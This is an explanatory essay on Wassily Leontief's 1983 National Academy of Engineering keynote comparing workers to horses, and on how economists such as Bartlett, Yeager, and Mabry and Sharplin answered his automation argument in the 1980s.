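# Wassily Leontief's 1983 paper comparing workers to horses, and the National Academy of Engineering symposium where he gave it

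## Leontief, the automation debate and the 1983 symposium

In 1983 the National Academy of Engineering, a society of leading American engineers that advises the US government, held a symposium on the long-term effects of technology on jobs. The economist Wassily Leontief gave the keynote, as the business professors Mabry and Sharplin note in *Does More Technology Create Unemployment?* (1986). His short paper compared workers with farm horses. Labour had always been the most important factor of production (factors of production are the things used to make goods and services, such as workers, machines, land or, once, horses). Leontief expected its role to shrink as that of horses had when farmers bought tractors. He had used horses as an analogy for workers since at least 1979, and journalists and economists still quote the line from his 1983 paper four decades later.

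### Leontief and his method

Leontief (1906–1999) grew up in Saint Petersburg and left Russia at nineteen to take a doctorate in Berlin. He briefly advised the government of China, came to the United States in 1931 and soon joined Harvard. He was still teaching there in 1973, when Dorfman wrote *Wassily Leontief's Contribution to Economics* and Leontief won the Nobel prize in economics for input-output analysis. By 1979 he was director of the Institute of Economic Analysis at New York University.

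Input-output analysis starts from a table of what each industry buys from every other, and uses it to trace how a change in one industry affects the rest. *The Leontief-BLS partnership* (Kohli 2001) reprints figures for two industries from Leontief's table for 1929. American car makers produced $5,454 million of output that year. They bought $548 million of goods from the sector Leontief labelled "other iron and steel", $1,445 million from within their own industry, and $871 million of labour. Dividing each purchase by output gives a coefficient. Each dollar of cars took about 10 cents of iron and steel, 26 cents of the car industry's own products and 16 cents of wages. Each dollar of iron and steel took 10 cents of the sector's own products and 33 cents of wages.

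If households want another $100 million of cars, the car industry must make more than that, because it uses some of its own output. Solving x = 100 + 0.265x gives about $136 million. Those cars need nearly $14 million of steel, and the steel industry must raise its output by about $15 million to deliver it, since it also uses some of what it makes. Wages rise by roughly $22 million in the car industry and $5 million in the steel industry. Multiplying the original $100 million by wages per dollar of cars would give only $16 million. The full 1929 table had 44 sectors.

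Economists linked the method directly to jobs in the 1940s. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics hired Leontief in 1941 and built a new table for 1939 that counted labour in years of work instead of dollars. With such a table, an economist can represent a new machine on a car assembly line by lowering the amount of labour per car, then calculate how many jobs the change removes. In 1947 three of the bureau's economists, Cornfield, Evans and Hoffenberg, asked whether the economy would reach full employment in 1950. They adjusted the 1939 coefficients for expected changes in technology, made assumptions about demand, and arrived at 34.4 million private jobs outside farming, compared with the 39.0 million required for full employment. Kohli reports that they stressed they were working out the consequences of assumptions and offered "no unconditional forecasts".

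Most economists use such tables with caution because the coefficients are fixed, while real producers change their mix of inputs when prices change, as the economist David Henderson explains in Econlib's *Wassily Leontief*. If wages rise, for example, producers buy machines. This limits the tables' use in a dispute about how fast firms will replace workers with machines. Leontief could calculate the effects of a given rate of automation, but he had to get the rate from somewhere else.

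### Why engineers held a meeting about jobs

The American unemployment rate stayed above 10% from September 1982 to June 1983. Alexander (1983), in *The New Economy*, a Time cover story dated 30 May, gave higher rates for Michigan (14.9%) and Ohio (13%). Car companies had put 211,000 workers, 19% of the industry's blue-collar workforce, on indefinite layoff. The steel industry was running at 42% of capacity, with 119,000 workers idle.

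Meanwhile, microelectronics had made computers small and cheap enough to put into machine tools, telephone exchanges and typewriters. The industrial robot was one result. *The future of work* (1982), a Bureau of Labor Statistics article, reports that the robot makers' trade association stressed that the machine was "reprogrammable and multifunctional", meaning that a factory could give it a different job by changing its instructions. The article also predicted that computers that turned dictation into text would reach the market within a few years. Robots were still few in number. Alexander quotes one estimate of 6,500 in the United States and as many as 36,000 in Japan. Japan's lead worried American manufacturers at least as much as the layoffs did, because they were losing sales to Japanese factories that already had robots.

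Machines probably caused little of the unemployment at that point. Alexander blamed mainly the recession, the worst since the 1930s, and then foreign competition. John Diebold, a consultant whose 1952 book had made "automation" a familiar word, told him that people predicted disaster from automation at the bottom of every recession and forgot about it a couple of years later. There was some truth in this, as a national commission had studied the same fear in the 1960s. But a recession could not explain everything in the figures. Over the previous ten years, which included both good times and bad, manufacturing employment had fallen by 1.6% while employment in services had grown by 55.3%.

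A year earlier, Congress's audit office, the GAO, had published a staff study of the question. *Advances In Automation Prompt Concern Over Increased U.S. Unemployment* (1982) found general agreement that automation was displacing people in the short run, with typesetters, telephone operators and railway workers suffering most. It reported that nobody knew the long-run effect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected up to 31% more jobs in 1990 than in 1978, with unemployment between 4% and 6%, but it had not estimated the effect of automation separately. Nobody had good data on what became of displaced workers either. The best the GAO could find was a study of 44 of the more than 1,000 New York typesetters who had lost their jobs. Many of the 44 had struggled to find work that paid as well or used their skills.

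The National Academy of Engineering took up this question at a symposium in 1983, perhaps on 30 June. The papers came out that year as the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983). As the title indicates, the academy wanted to look past the recession, and engineers had a stake in the answer because they designed the machines. Leontief's paper, "National Perspective: The Definition of Problems and Opportunities", comes right after a two-page introduction. The sentence about horses is on its first page, page 3 of the book.

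### Where the horses came from

Later writers disagree about when Leontief first made the comparison. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, put it in 1983. Porter's 2016 New York Times column, *Jobs threatened by machines*, places it "35 years ago", or about 1981. An online essay, *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, dates it to 1966 but cites nothing from that year. Oxford University Press published a collection of Leontief's papers, *Essays in economics*, in 1966, which may be the source of that date.

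Leontief had written about automation as early as 1952, when *Scientific American* published his essay "Machines and Man" in an issue with several articles on automatic control (vol. 187, no. 3). In its summary of the essay, the magazine asks whether industry could afford automatic control systems and whether they would cause "widespread technological unemployment", meaning the loss of work to machines. The summary does not mention horses, and none of the later writers just named quotes a horse comparison from the essay.

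The earliest firm date for the horse comparison is 1979, when the magazine Challenge published *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979) in its September/October issue. The article was drawn from Leontief's testimony to the Joint Economic Committee of Congress early that year. In it, he uses horses to make a point about labour productivity, which is output divided by the number of workers or the hours they work. Economists usually treat a rise in labour productivity as good news for workers. Leontief asked what would happen if someone measured horses the same way. If farmers in a district that harvests 1,000 tonnes of grain every year go from 100 horses and 2 tractors to 10 horses and 20 tractors (the numbers are only an illustration), the harvest per horse rises from 10 tonnes to 100, and the harvest per tractor falls from 500 tonnes to 50. By this measure the horses have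 become ten times as productive and the tractors less productive, even though the farmers are getting rid of the horses because tractors do the work more cheaply.

His human example was the telephone exchange. Thirty years earlier it had taken several thousand operators to handle a million long-distance calls, and by 1979 it took a few dozen. Calls per operator would peak when one operator remained, he wrote, and become infinite when the company let that operator go. Productivity can therefore rise whether workers are becoming more valuable or unnecessary, and an economist cannot tell which from the productivity figure alone.

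The rest of the article is about working hours. The average week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s. Real wages, meaning pay measured by what it can buy, were rising, and families took part of the gain as leisure. Leontief called this voluntary technological unemployment, because machines reduced the hours of work and people welcomed the reduction. The decline then stopped, and in 1977 the week was still 41.8 hours, even after an adjustment for longer holidays, although wages and technology had kept advancing. He concluded that technological unemployment was about to become involuntary, with some people working full weeks and others unable to find work.

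The hours figures alone don't establish that conclusion. If people stopped shortening their work week because they wanted more goods, no one would necessarily end up out of work. The economics blog Conversable Economist makes roughly this objection, arguing that technology keeps producing new things people want to buy, so they keep working to pay for them. Leontief partly conceded the point. He thought Americans would probably have kept cutting their hours if real wages had risen faster. He based his case for a change of direction more on the machines. A member of his research team had visited a new copper smelter that cost $450 million to build and needed fewer than fifty workers a shift.

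He also considered the market remedy of letting wages fall until workers are cheap enough to hire. He thought it would work only until the machines improved again, and that in many operations "even dirt-cheap labor" could not compete with them. More investment would create jobs, but it would also bring in more labour-saving technology, and each job needed more capital than the last. He put the capital needed per job at $20,000 in 1979, up from $10,000 twenty years earlier, and expected it to reach $50,000 or more in another twenty years. He rejected holding back the technology as "Luddite medicine", after the English textile workers who smashed knitting machines in the early nineteenth century.

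That left work sharing, spreading the available work over more people through shorter hours, longer holidays, earlier retirement or longer schooling. Shorter hours cut pay, so he paired them with an income policy, his term for topping up wages with transfers from outside the market, such as social security. He thought the market would no longer bring this about unaided, but voters might, because "human beings are not horses; they can reason", and in a democracy they can vote. This is the first time he mentions horses in connection with policy, and he does so to distinguish them from people, since horses had no say in what happened after the tractor arrived.

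In September 1982 Leontief returned to Scientific American with "The Distribution of Work and Income", from which Conversable Economist reprints long extracts. He broadened his earlier claim, arguing that machines had previously replaced muscle but were now taking over the functions of the human nervous system, in offices and services as well as factories. Labour had been the principal factor of production since time immemorial, he wrote, but there were reasons to believe it "will not retain this status in the future". He made the same central claim in his 1983 keynote.

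Leontief also discussed income in the essay. Adam and Eve lived well in Paradise without working, he observed, but if modern people found themselves there, nobody would earn a wage and everybody would starve until someone devised new income policies. His happier example was a prosperous Iowa farm. Fifty years earlier, the family had worked 75 or 80 hours a week behind a team of horses, and nearly all its income amounted to wages. By 1982 it worked far less and lived far better, because it owned the machinery and collected the return on it.

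The farm example illustrates well who gains from machines, but it is poor evidence that the change can be painless. Conversable Economist points out that agriculture employed 25–30% of American workers when the family still used horses, and 2–3% by 1982. Leontief chose a family that stayed and owned the tractor, while roughly nine in ten of its neighbours had left farming.

On 30 April 1983 the newsletter Bottom Line Personal ran a short article in which Leontief set out the comparison between workers and horses in full. He wrote that tractors, cars and trucks had made horses unnecessary, and that a farmer could not put off the change by feeding his horses fewer oats. This was the 1979 argument about wage cuts, applied to horses. Getting rid of the horses had caused no political trouble because "horses don't vote". People were a harder case, and with fewer of them needed, he wrote, the market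 could no longer be relied on to distribute income by paying for work. The article also addressed the standard reply that services would absorb displaced workers. He agreed that people were buying more services, a movement he would call the "lateral shift" in his keynote, but noted that banks and typing pools were automating too.

A month later he told Time, "Human workers will go the way of the horse." He told Alexander that the only solution was to lengthen vacations, shorten hours and share out the jobs. If the academy did meet on 30 June, the gist of his keynote had appeared in Time four weeks before he gave it.

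## What Leontief's 1983 paper argued and proposed

Leontief's keynote, "National Perspective: The Definition of Problems and Opportunities", is a short essay with no mathematical model and no date for its forecast. The blog Fabius Maximus reprints the text from the National Research Council volume. Leontief told the engineers that the industrial revolution that began with the steam engine was over, and that the electronic chip would dominate the next age. He expected the new technology to bring at least as much progress as the old, and at least as quickly. But to make full use of it, people would probably have to change their economic, social and cultural institutions as radically as they had in moving from a preindustrial to an industrial society.

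### Why computers differ from steam engines

For 200 years machines had taken over heavy physical work, yet labour had become more important because, Leontief argued, somebody had to control the machines. As machines grew more powerful and intricate, controlling them took more thought, so employers wanted more labour of this kind and competition drove up real wages. Families took part of the gain as leisure, which he called voluntary technological unemployment. In 1983 he put the average American working week of a century earlier at over 70 hours, a little above his 1979 figure, and gave no source.

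Leontief argued that computers and robots were replacing people in mental work just as mechanical power had replaced them in physical work. A labourer who lost his job to a steam engine could still be paid to think and to guide a machine. If Leontief was right, workers could not count on finding new work this way again, because they would have much less to offer employers once machines did the thinking too.

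Leontief largely asserted this history without demonstrating it, and he did not try to measure how much of the rise in wages came from the growing mental demands of work. He also observed that bulldozers move earth that no team of labourers or draught animals could have moved, and that computers carry out operations that no human mind could. This comparison proves less than it seems to, because a machine doesn't put anyone out of work by doing something nobody could do before.

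### The sentence about horses

Leontief wrote that a machine can in principle replace any worker who does a job by following specific instructions. He concluded from this, in the paper's famous sentence, that "the role of humans as the most important factor of production" was "bound to diminish" in the same way as the role of horses on farms, which "was first diminished and then eliminated by the introduction of tractors".

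Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the line without the sentence about instructions, which makes it look like a claim about all human work. The original covers only workers who follow specific instructions. The phrase "in principle" leaves open the cost of replacing them, and Leontief did not estimate how many workers spend their days following such instructions. A telephone operator of the time mostly did, while a nurse does so for only part of a shift. Horses disappeared from farm work altogether, but Leontief wrote only that humans would lose importance, and in proposing his remedy he assumed that most people would still have jobs, with shorter hours.

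He turned next to the usual reassurance that workers who lose jobs in one industry will find work in another, perhaps after retraining. He called this invalid as a general proposition, and wrote that one might as well claim that people could necessarily have found another productive use for the horses that lost their jobs in transport and agriculture. The word "necessarily" matters because a single counterexample is enough to show that no economic law guarantees new work for a displaced factor of production. The example does not show that displaced workers will fail to find work, and Leontief presented no evidence on how many had failed to find it.

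The history of horses illustrates his point better than his own explanation did. Railways replaced the stagecoach and the telegraph replaced the Pony Express, yet Brynjolfsson and McAfee report that the number of American horses and mules rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. Farms needed them, and so did the growing cities, where they pulled cabs and omnibuses. An observer in 1900 could have concluded from the previous sixty years that new technology always makes more work for horses. By 1960 only three million were left. The railway had taken over one of the horse's jobs, but the internal combustion engine took over nearly all of them within a few decades. So a long record of displaced workers finding new jobs is reassuring only if computers are more like the railway than the engine. Leontief thought they were like the engine, because they could take over mental work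 in every industry.

### Why lower wages would only buy time

Leontief agreed that workers could keep their jobs for a while by accepting less pay, and that in some cases they had. Smaller rations of oats could likewise delay the replacement of horses by tractors. But he argued that the delay would be temporary, because machines can go on improving "without any limits" while oats and wages can fall only so far, and the limits are narrow for people. He was more careful in this paper than in the newsletter article that Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) reprints, where he had ruled out any delay.

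Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a machine costs $20 for every hour of human work it replaces, and that this cost falls by 10% a year. After t years it is 20 × 0.9^t dollars. The machine becomes cheaper than a worker paid $15 an hour after about 2.7 years. If the worker accepts $8, this takes about 8.7 years, so a pay cut of nearly half delays it by six years. If nobody can live on less than $8 an hour, the worker can't delay it further by taking another cut.

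This result needs several assumptions:

- The machine does the whole job as well as the worker does, and the worker does not become more productive in the meantime.
- The machine's cost keeps falling until it is below the lowest possible wage. If it levels off at $10, the worker on $8 keeps the job.
- Machines are plentiful. If they are scarce, their owners will use them where they earn most, and comparative advantage (being relatively better at one task than another) can leave paid work for people even where machines are better at everything.
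- The lowest possible wage stays at $8.

The last of these is less certain than it seems. Leontief was writing about real wages, and machines that make food and clothing cheaper also reduce the money a person needs to live on. If the $8 minimum falls by 4% a year, the cost of the machine will take about 14 years to drop below it, but if the minimum falls by 10% a year, as fast as the cost of the machine, that will never happen. Leontief did not discuss this possibility. His argument is sound if machines become cheaper faster than the things people need, but he gave no figures for either.

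Farms used horses and tractors side by side for a long time. Olmstead and Rhode, in *Reshaping the Landscape*, explain this as a problem of replacing capital. A farmer with a healthy team has already paid for it, so he compares the tractor with the cost of keeping those horses, and he may reasonably wait until they are old. On this view, they find that the shift to tractors was far more rapid than historians had generally thought. The prices of horses and feed also responded to the spread of tractors, so cheap oats may well have kept some teams in work a little longer, as in Leontief's analogy. An employer has not bought his workers, so he has less reason to wait, although training costs and severance pay have some of the same effect.

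### Services, productivity and trade

Employment in services was growing quickly, which was odd if machines were replacing people. Leontief attributed this growth to the lateral shift, which he thought would occur even without new technology. Part of the shift comes from consumers, who spend a growing share of their income on services as they get richer. The rest comes from businesses that start buying services they used to provide for themselves. For example, when a car company closes its cleaning department and hires a cleaning firm, statisticians record fewer jobs in manufacturing and more in services, although the same number of people may be doing the same cleaning.

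Meanwhile, computers were removing jobs within services, and he believed they were doing so even faster than in the "old smokestack industries". Employment figures show only the net effect of automation and growing demand. If demand for services grows by 5% a year and new equipment reduces the labour needed for each unit of service by 3% a year, employment in services rises by nearly 2% a year, which makes the automation easy to overlook. If demand growth slows to 2%, employment falls by about 1% a year, even though firms are automating no faster. Leontief expected such a turn because the lateral shift would have to slow down once services made up 60, 70 or even 90% of total output.

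That ceiling limits only services' share of the economy. Even at 90% of output, services can grow as fast as the economy does, and jobs disappear only if firms save labour faster than output grows. Leontief estimated neither rate. He admitted that nobody could interpret the employment figures properly without a much more detailed study of displacement. His own input-output tables suited such a study, since they record what a car company buys from cleaning firms separately from the labour it uses itself, but he did not use them for this in the keynote.

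Competition had raised both real wages and labour's share of national income while machines were making workers' minds more valuable. Leontief also thought that, with computers, the same competition was likely to push both down. This could happen even if nearly everyone had a job.

Rising labour productivity did not reassure Leontief, for the reason he had given in 1979. He returned to the example of a telephone exchange, this time with 1,500 operators at manual switchboards and the same number of calls every year. If there are 3 million calls a year (Leontief did not give a number), each operator accounts for 2,000 at the start, 20,000 when automatic switchboards have reduced the staff to 150, and 3 million when one operator remains. The number of calls per automatic switchboard falls throughout and is lowest when the machines handle every call.

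Leontief pointed out that employers base their decisions on the total cost of producing the same output with each technology, not on such ratios. By that test, tractors made horses less useful. If new technology reduces the demand for labour and the number of people looking for work does not also fall, the result is involuntary technological unemployment. However, Leontief held the number of calls constant, which excluded the possibility that people would make more calls if they were cheaper. This makes no difference for a fully automatic exchange, which needs no operators however many calls there are. But it matters a great deal where machines do only part of a job, because a firm whose workers each produce twice as much still needs all of them if lower prices double its sales.

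Leontief last applied his argument to trade, a concern of American manufacturers. Simple textile production had moved from the United States, Japan and Western Europe to countries such as India and Brazil, and low wages gave Korea and Taiwan an advantage in simple electronics. He expected automation to reduce the advantage of low wages. Suppose a shirt costs $10 to make in America, including $6 in wages. A country with wages one-fifth as high can make it for $5.20. If automation cuts the American cost to $5, including $1 in wages, an equally automated foreign factory saves only 80 cents, which is less than the dollar it costs to ship the shirt. Industries that had left would therefore tend to return, but they would bring few jobs because they would return only once they needed few workers. Leontief did not say what would happen to the workers they left behind in India or Korea.

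The lengths of the working week are the only measurements in Leontief's argument. The 1,500 operators and the "5 or 10 years" in which the exchange replaces them are illustrations. He gave reasons for his views on wage cuts and productivity, but gave none for his claims that machines would improve without limit and that computers were displacing people faster in services than in factories. His forecast depends heavily on both claims.

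### Sharing the work and topping up the pay

Leontief wrote that the market would not solve the problem, or would solve it the way it had "efficiently eliminated the use of horses in agriculture". When tractors reduced the demand for horses, farmers bred fewer of them and got rid of those they had, until the supply matched the demand. An economist can call that efficient because farmers stopped keeping horses that cost more than their work was worth, but nobody would accept the same adjustment for people.

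If horses could have voted and joined the Republican or Democratic Party, he went on, things would have turned out very differently. The country could certainly have afforded to put 20 million unemployed horses out to pasture. Declaring the pasture necessary for national defence and including its cost in the military budget might have been enough to get the money from Congress. The joke's serious point is that voters can choose to support people whose labour is no longer in demand. Brynjolfsson and McAfee list voting among several important differences between humans and horses that they say Leontief missed, but he had already brought it up in 1979. Their stronger objection is that people often want other people to serve, teach or entertain them. Leontief did not consider this preference in the keynote, and it would preserve some jobs however good the machines became.

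"Speaking seriously," he then returned to the remedy he had proposed in 1979, which combined income policies with work sharing, now called "labor sharing". Work sharing would prevent a split between people with full-time jobs and people with none. For example, if 100 people work 40 hours each and machines take over a quarter of the 4,000 hours, employers can keep 75 people full time and dismiss 25, or keep all 100 for 30 hours each. The second option works only if the people are reasonably interchangeable, since a hospital, for instance, cannot give a surgeon's spare hours to a typist.

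With shorter hours at $15 an hour, each of the 100 workers would earn $450 a week instead of $600. Trade unions usually ask for a higher hourly rate to make up the difference, which in this case would mean $20 an hour. Leontief thought this would defeat the purpose, because it would speed up the introduction of labour-saving machines. Any machine that costs between $15 and $20 per hour of work replaced would become worth buying, and employers would need even fewer hours of labour. He wanted wages to keep reflecting what the machines could do, so that firms would keep choosing the cheapest method of production.

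The missing $150 a week would have to come from outside the market. Leontief noted that Americans already had such income policies in social security, unemployment insurance and Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. In 1979 he had also pointed to the European practice of paying supplementary benefits to people working short hours. Extending these schemes would mean strengthening old institutions and creating new ones, which he did not expect to be easy or smooth.

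He did not say in the keynote who would pay. In the 1982 essay that Conversable Economist quotes, he had written of transfers from "other income shares", which would mean income such as profits, interest and rent. For the 100 workers, the transfers would come to $15,000 a week. If the machines cost $10 for each hour of work they replace, their owners save $5,000 a week on the 1,000 hours, so even a tax that took the entire saving would cover only a third of the transfers. Leontief had also warned in 1979 that a very large rise in labour's share of national income, if it came through wages, would reduce investment and slow growth. Heavy taxes on profits could have a similar effect.

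Brynjolfsson and McAfee suggest giving people a stake in the machines, which is closer to the Iowa farm in Leontief's 1982 essay. Their model is Alaska, which puts part of its oil revenue into a fund and pays every eligible resident a yearly dividend. A worker who lost $150 a week would lose $7,800 a year, and the 2014 dividend of $1,884 would replace about a quarter of that.

### Leisure and creative imagination

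Leontief thought the change would also require different values. The Puritan work ethic, which dated from the sixteenth century, had served industrial society well but would gradually have to give way to another attitude to life. To those who wondered what ordinary people would do with so much free time, he pointed to the upper classes of Victorian England, who did not seem to have been demoralised by idleness. Some hunted, some went into politics, and others produced some of the greatest poetry, literature and science. This is thin evidence, because these people had money, education and high standing, and a laid-off steelworker may have none of them. The example does suggest that the misery of unemployment comes partly from losing income and status, and Leontief's transfers would replace at least some of the income.

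Only near the end of the paper, Leontief named creative imagination as an exception to the advance of machines, calling it "the only faculty that seems to be irreplaceable by machines". He wrote that art and science could not progress without it and that every kind of leadership, particularly entrepreneurship, required it. He hedged the claim that machines could not replace it with "seems" and gave no argument for it. He did not expect imagination to provide many jobs, because only a relatively few outstanding people win general recognition for theirs. Everyone else would use theirs privately, in unpaid cultural pursuits. He concluded that schools should keep training people for work, but that developing taste and the ability to enjoy such pursuits would become increasingly important.

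## How other speakers and critics answered in the 1980s

At least seven chapters follow Leontief's keynote in the symposium volume, from "Technological Trends" to "Should Government Become Actively Involved?" The National Research Council's web pages for these chapters list titles and page numbers but no authors or text, so it is unclear who else spoke and whether the other speakers agreed with him.

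Congress was looking into the same question, and in June 1983 a science subcommittee and a budget task force held seven days of joint hearings, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Technology and employment* (1984). Bartlett (1984), in *Is Industrial Innovation Destroying Jobs?*, quotes the Stanford economist Nathan Rosenberg's testimony to the House that year. Rosenberg said new technology had always removed particular jobs, as when the electric light put candle-makers out of business and the car did the same to saddlers and whip-makers. He cared about the total number of jobs, which he thought people judged badly because they can easily picture the jobs a machine will remove, but not the products that somebody will later invent with it. He saw no evidence that technology was about to cause far more unemployment than it had in the past.

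The charge of bias against Leontief is fair, because his examples were telephone exchanges and smelters that needed fewer workers. But it doesn't show that the unforeseen jobs will arrive, and Leontief had argued that computers made the past a poor guide. Rosenberg's own example shows the difficulty, since saddlers and whip-makers could learn another trade after the car arrived but horses could not.

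The economist Barry Bluestone was closer to Leontief on policy. As Mabry and Sharplin summarise him, he wanted the government to rebuild the social safety net, extend regulation and make companies bear the social costs of moving their plants. Unlike Leontief, whose main worry was what machines could do, he worried most about how easily companies could move. Mabry and Sharplin took Bluestone's views from a report in Chemical and Engineering News of 1 August 1983, and cited the magazine Research Management for Rosenberg's testimony. They did not say that either man attended the academy's symposium.

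Leontief told Time that workers would go the way of the horse. Alongside his remark, Alexander quoted a former French finance minister's reply: "Nonsense. People can adjust, unless they're asses." In two papers, the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, tried to explain how people would adjust.

### Where the saved money goes

Bruce Bartlett had been executive director of the Joint Economic Committee, which heard Leontief's testimony in 1979. His paper came out of a Cato conference on industrial policy, meaning government efforts to steer industry. Leland Yeager, an economist at the University of Virginia, wrote in a printed comment that the organisers had expected Leontief too, but had told Yeager shortly beforehand that Leontief would not attend.

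Bartlett began with a version of Adam Smith's pinmakers in which ten men working separately made ten pins a day between them, but 48,000 once they divided up the work. The labour in each pin fell to 1/4,800 of what it had been, so the trade would need more workers only if sales rose more than 4,800-fold. Bartlett thought this possible if the price fell as far as the labour, since a pin had previously cost a day's wages. If sales rose less, customers would have money left over for other things, and if the pinmakers kept prices high, they would have profits to spend. Either way, the money would create work in other industries.

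A possible answer in Leontief's keynote was that those other industries were automating too. He had tried a different answer in a 1978 article that Bartlett quotes. He wrote that each long-distance operator would soon handle 10 million calls instead of 1,000, and asked how fast the economy would have to grow to keep all the operators employed. On those figures, people would have to make 10,000 times as many calls. The necessary investment might leave very little for consumption, and society would resemble a miser who starves while his savings grow.

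This is one of Leontief's weaker arguments. The number of telephone operators doesn't need to stay constant if former operators can do other work. Yeager called this kind of reasoning a fallacy of composition, because employment can fall in telephone exchanges, typesetting and crop-picking without falling overall.

Bartlett thought Leontief was repeating David Ricardo, the nineteenth-century economist who first believed that machines benefited everyone and later decided that they could hurt workers by reducing labour's share of income. He cited John Hicks against both men. Hicks reasoned that a firm adopts an invention only if it lowers costs, that lower costs free resources, and that national income rises once those resources move to new uses. He also held that more of one factor of production always raises the combined income of all the others. However, an individual factor could still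 lose under either result. More tractors could raise the combined income of farmers, landowners and horses while the horses' share fell to zero.

Herbert Simon, who worked on both economics and computing, gave Bartlett a better argument. Simon held that workers receive nearly all the gains from automation unless automation raises the interest rate. Suppose a worker produces $40,000 a year with $80,000 of equipment. If investors earn 10% on the equipment, they receive $8,000 and the worker gets $32,000. With $160,000 of better equipment, the worker produces $60,000. If investors still earn 10%, they receive $16,000 and the wage rises to $44,000. But if the return rises to 20%, they receive $32,000 and the wage falls to $28,000, although output is up by half. Simon expected high profits to attract more investment, which would bring the return back down. His argument is strong as long as the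 new equipment needs workers. If machines could run without them, investors could keep adding machines without competing for labour.

Bartlett concluded that nothing in theory shows that technological progress in a free market can do anything "except make everyone better off". This goes further than Hicks did, and it contradicts what Bartlett had written one page earlier. There he had "little doubt" that an economist could build a model with Leontief's outcome, but suggested that the outcome might be so remote that worrying about it was like worrying about the sun burning out. So he disagreed with Leontief partly about timing, though Leontief had given no date.

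### What the employment figures could prove

Bartlett also looked for signs of harm in fifty years of American statistics. Employees' pay had risen from 63.4% of national income in 1930 to 75.2% in 1983, whereas Leontief feared labour's share would fall. Yeager agreed with Bartlett's conclusion but did not trust this figure. Farmers and other self-employed people had been taking jobs as employees. When a farmer gives up his land and earns the same in a factory, employees' share of national income goes up even though nobody is paid more. The rise had also stopped by 1970, when the share was 75.5%.

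Bartlett found only four years since 1948 in which productivity rose and employment fell. Yeager thought this also proved little, and called the tables and charts "little more than decoration". Productivity and employment can rise together after a recession because sales are recovering, regardless of how machines affect employment.

The figures on leisure are more useful. Leontief had stressed that the working week stopped shrinking in the 1940s. According to Bartlett, output per person grew by 2.1% a year from 1947 to 1981, while weekly hours fell by only 0.4% a year. But the share of people aged 65 and over in the labour force fell from 27% in 1948 to 11.9% in 1982. Bartlett concluded that Americans preferred to take their leisure all at once, at the end of their working lives. This weakens Leontief's claim that voluntary technological unemployment had ended. It may also support his remedy,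 which included work sharing through earlier retirement and income policies such as social security, which helped to pay for that retirement.

Bartlett found no trend towards inequality either. The top 5% received 17.5% of income in 1947 and 16% in 1980. But his table also shows that between 1970 and 1980 the share of the richest fifth rose from 40.9% to 42.7%, while that of the poorest fifth fell from 5.4% to 5.1%. These changes are small, and nothing in the table links them to machines.

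Bartlett thought the 1960s had largely settled the matter. Unemployment fell from 6.5% in 1961 to 3.4% in 1969, and a national commission concluded in 1966 that weak demand had caused the earlier unemployment. It found that technology helped determine which workers lost their jobs, but that demand mattered far more for how many did and for how long. "Technology eliminates jobs, not work," the commission wrote. Mabry and Sharplin quote the same report's warning that there was "no ground for complacency" and present the warning as another false alarm. The commission's explanation fits the 1982 recession well, but it does not answer Leontief's long-run argument, because if machines could supply whatever people wanted, higher demand would create more work for machines rather than people.

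### Unlimited wants and the $22 wage

Mabry and Sharplin wrote that nobody could fairly call Leontief a Luddite, and said he was worried about how technology affects different income groups. Their own argument assumes that people's wants are unlimited, so however much machines produce, people will want more goods, services or free time. They concluded that in the long run, anyone without a job will have chosen leisure, through shorter weeks, earlier retirement or fewer working members in each family.

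Unlimited wants guarantee a market for more output, but not that people will produce it. If customers buy twice as much of everything and machines reduce the labour in each item by three-quarters, total hours of work fall by half. Americans wanted more food and transport than ever when farmers and hauliers got rid of their horses. Mabry and Sharplin must also assume that human labour will stay worth paying for, which Leontief disputed.

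Mabry and Sharplin also wrote that robots doing all our work "might be fine", given time to shorten the working week to zero. Leontief might well have agreed, but he asked what people would live on. They did not say who would pay a worker who chose a zero-hour week and so earned no wages.

Mabry and Sharplin reviewed earlier predictions that had failed. In 1961 Walter Buckingham wrote that Detroit had about 160,000 unemployed people who would probably never go back to making cars, and 300,000 new jobs appeared within four years. In 1965 the business leader John Snyder said automation was eliminating more than 40,000 jobs a week. At 40,000 a week, the total over the next 988 weeks would be about 39.5 million (Mabry and Sharplin print 30.5 million), yet total employment grew dramatically. This record is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of mass unemployment, but it doesn't refute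 Snyder, because some employers can eliminate 40,000 jobs a week while others create more.

Mabry and Sharplin blamed the unemployment that did occur on wages above the market level. A car worker received about $22 an hour including benefits, while similar jobs elsewhere paid $12. They called the extra $10 economic rent, meaning pay above what it takes to attract someone to the job. Workers could get it only if a union limited competition for their jobs and tariffs or quotas limited competition for the cars. When such a worker lost his job, he held out for another at the old rate.

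Waiting for the factory job can make financial sense. At 2,000 hours a year, someone who waits a year gives up $24,000 from the $12-an-hour job. If the factory then takes him back, he earns $20,000 a year more than he would have at that job and recovers the loss in about 14 months. But he could also take the $12 job and leave it when the factory recalled him, so the difference in pay does not by itself explain why he would stay at home.

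Both sides agreed that high wages also encourage firms to buy machines. For this reason, Leontief opposed raising hourly pay to make up for shorter hours. Mabry and Sharplin cited as evidence an estimate by William Abernathy of Harvard that Ford could keep only half its 1978 workforce if it was to match the efficiency of Japanese car makers. They thought competitive wages would have made so large a cut unnecessary. The estimate does not establish this, because it measures the gap with Japan but not how much of that gap came from wages.

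Mabry and Sharplin thought displaced workers in a competitive market would soon find other jobs, if necessary after wages elsewhere fell far enough for employers to hire them. Leontief had already replied in his keynote that lower wages would only delay replacement. Mabry and Sharplin did not address that argument, and their definition of involuntary unemployment excludes the problem it raises. The definition covers only people who cannot find work at any wage in any occupation, so if the market wage fell to $2 an hour, someone who refused to work for it would count as unemployed by choice. Their explanation suits a laid-off car worker in 1983 who could still find work at $12 an hour, but it is of little use for a future in which the market wage itself is too low to live on.

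Mabry and Sharplin conceded that speed matters. They thought technological advance of 2 or 3% a year brought almost nothing but benefits. Many people feared that workers and institutions could not adapt to a rate of 20 or 30%, and Mabry and Sharplin accepted that very rapid change could do more harm than good. They left it to the critics to prove that this was happening.

### Whether Leontief called the invisible hand obsolete

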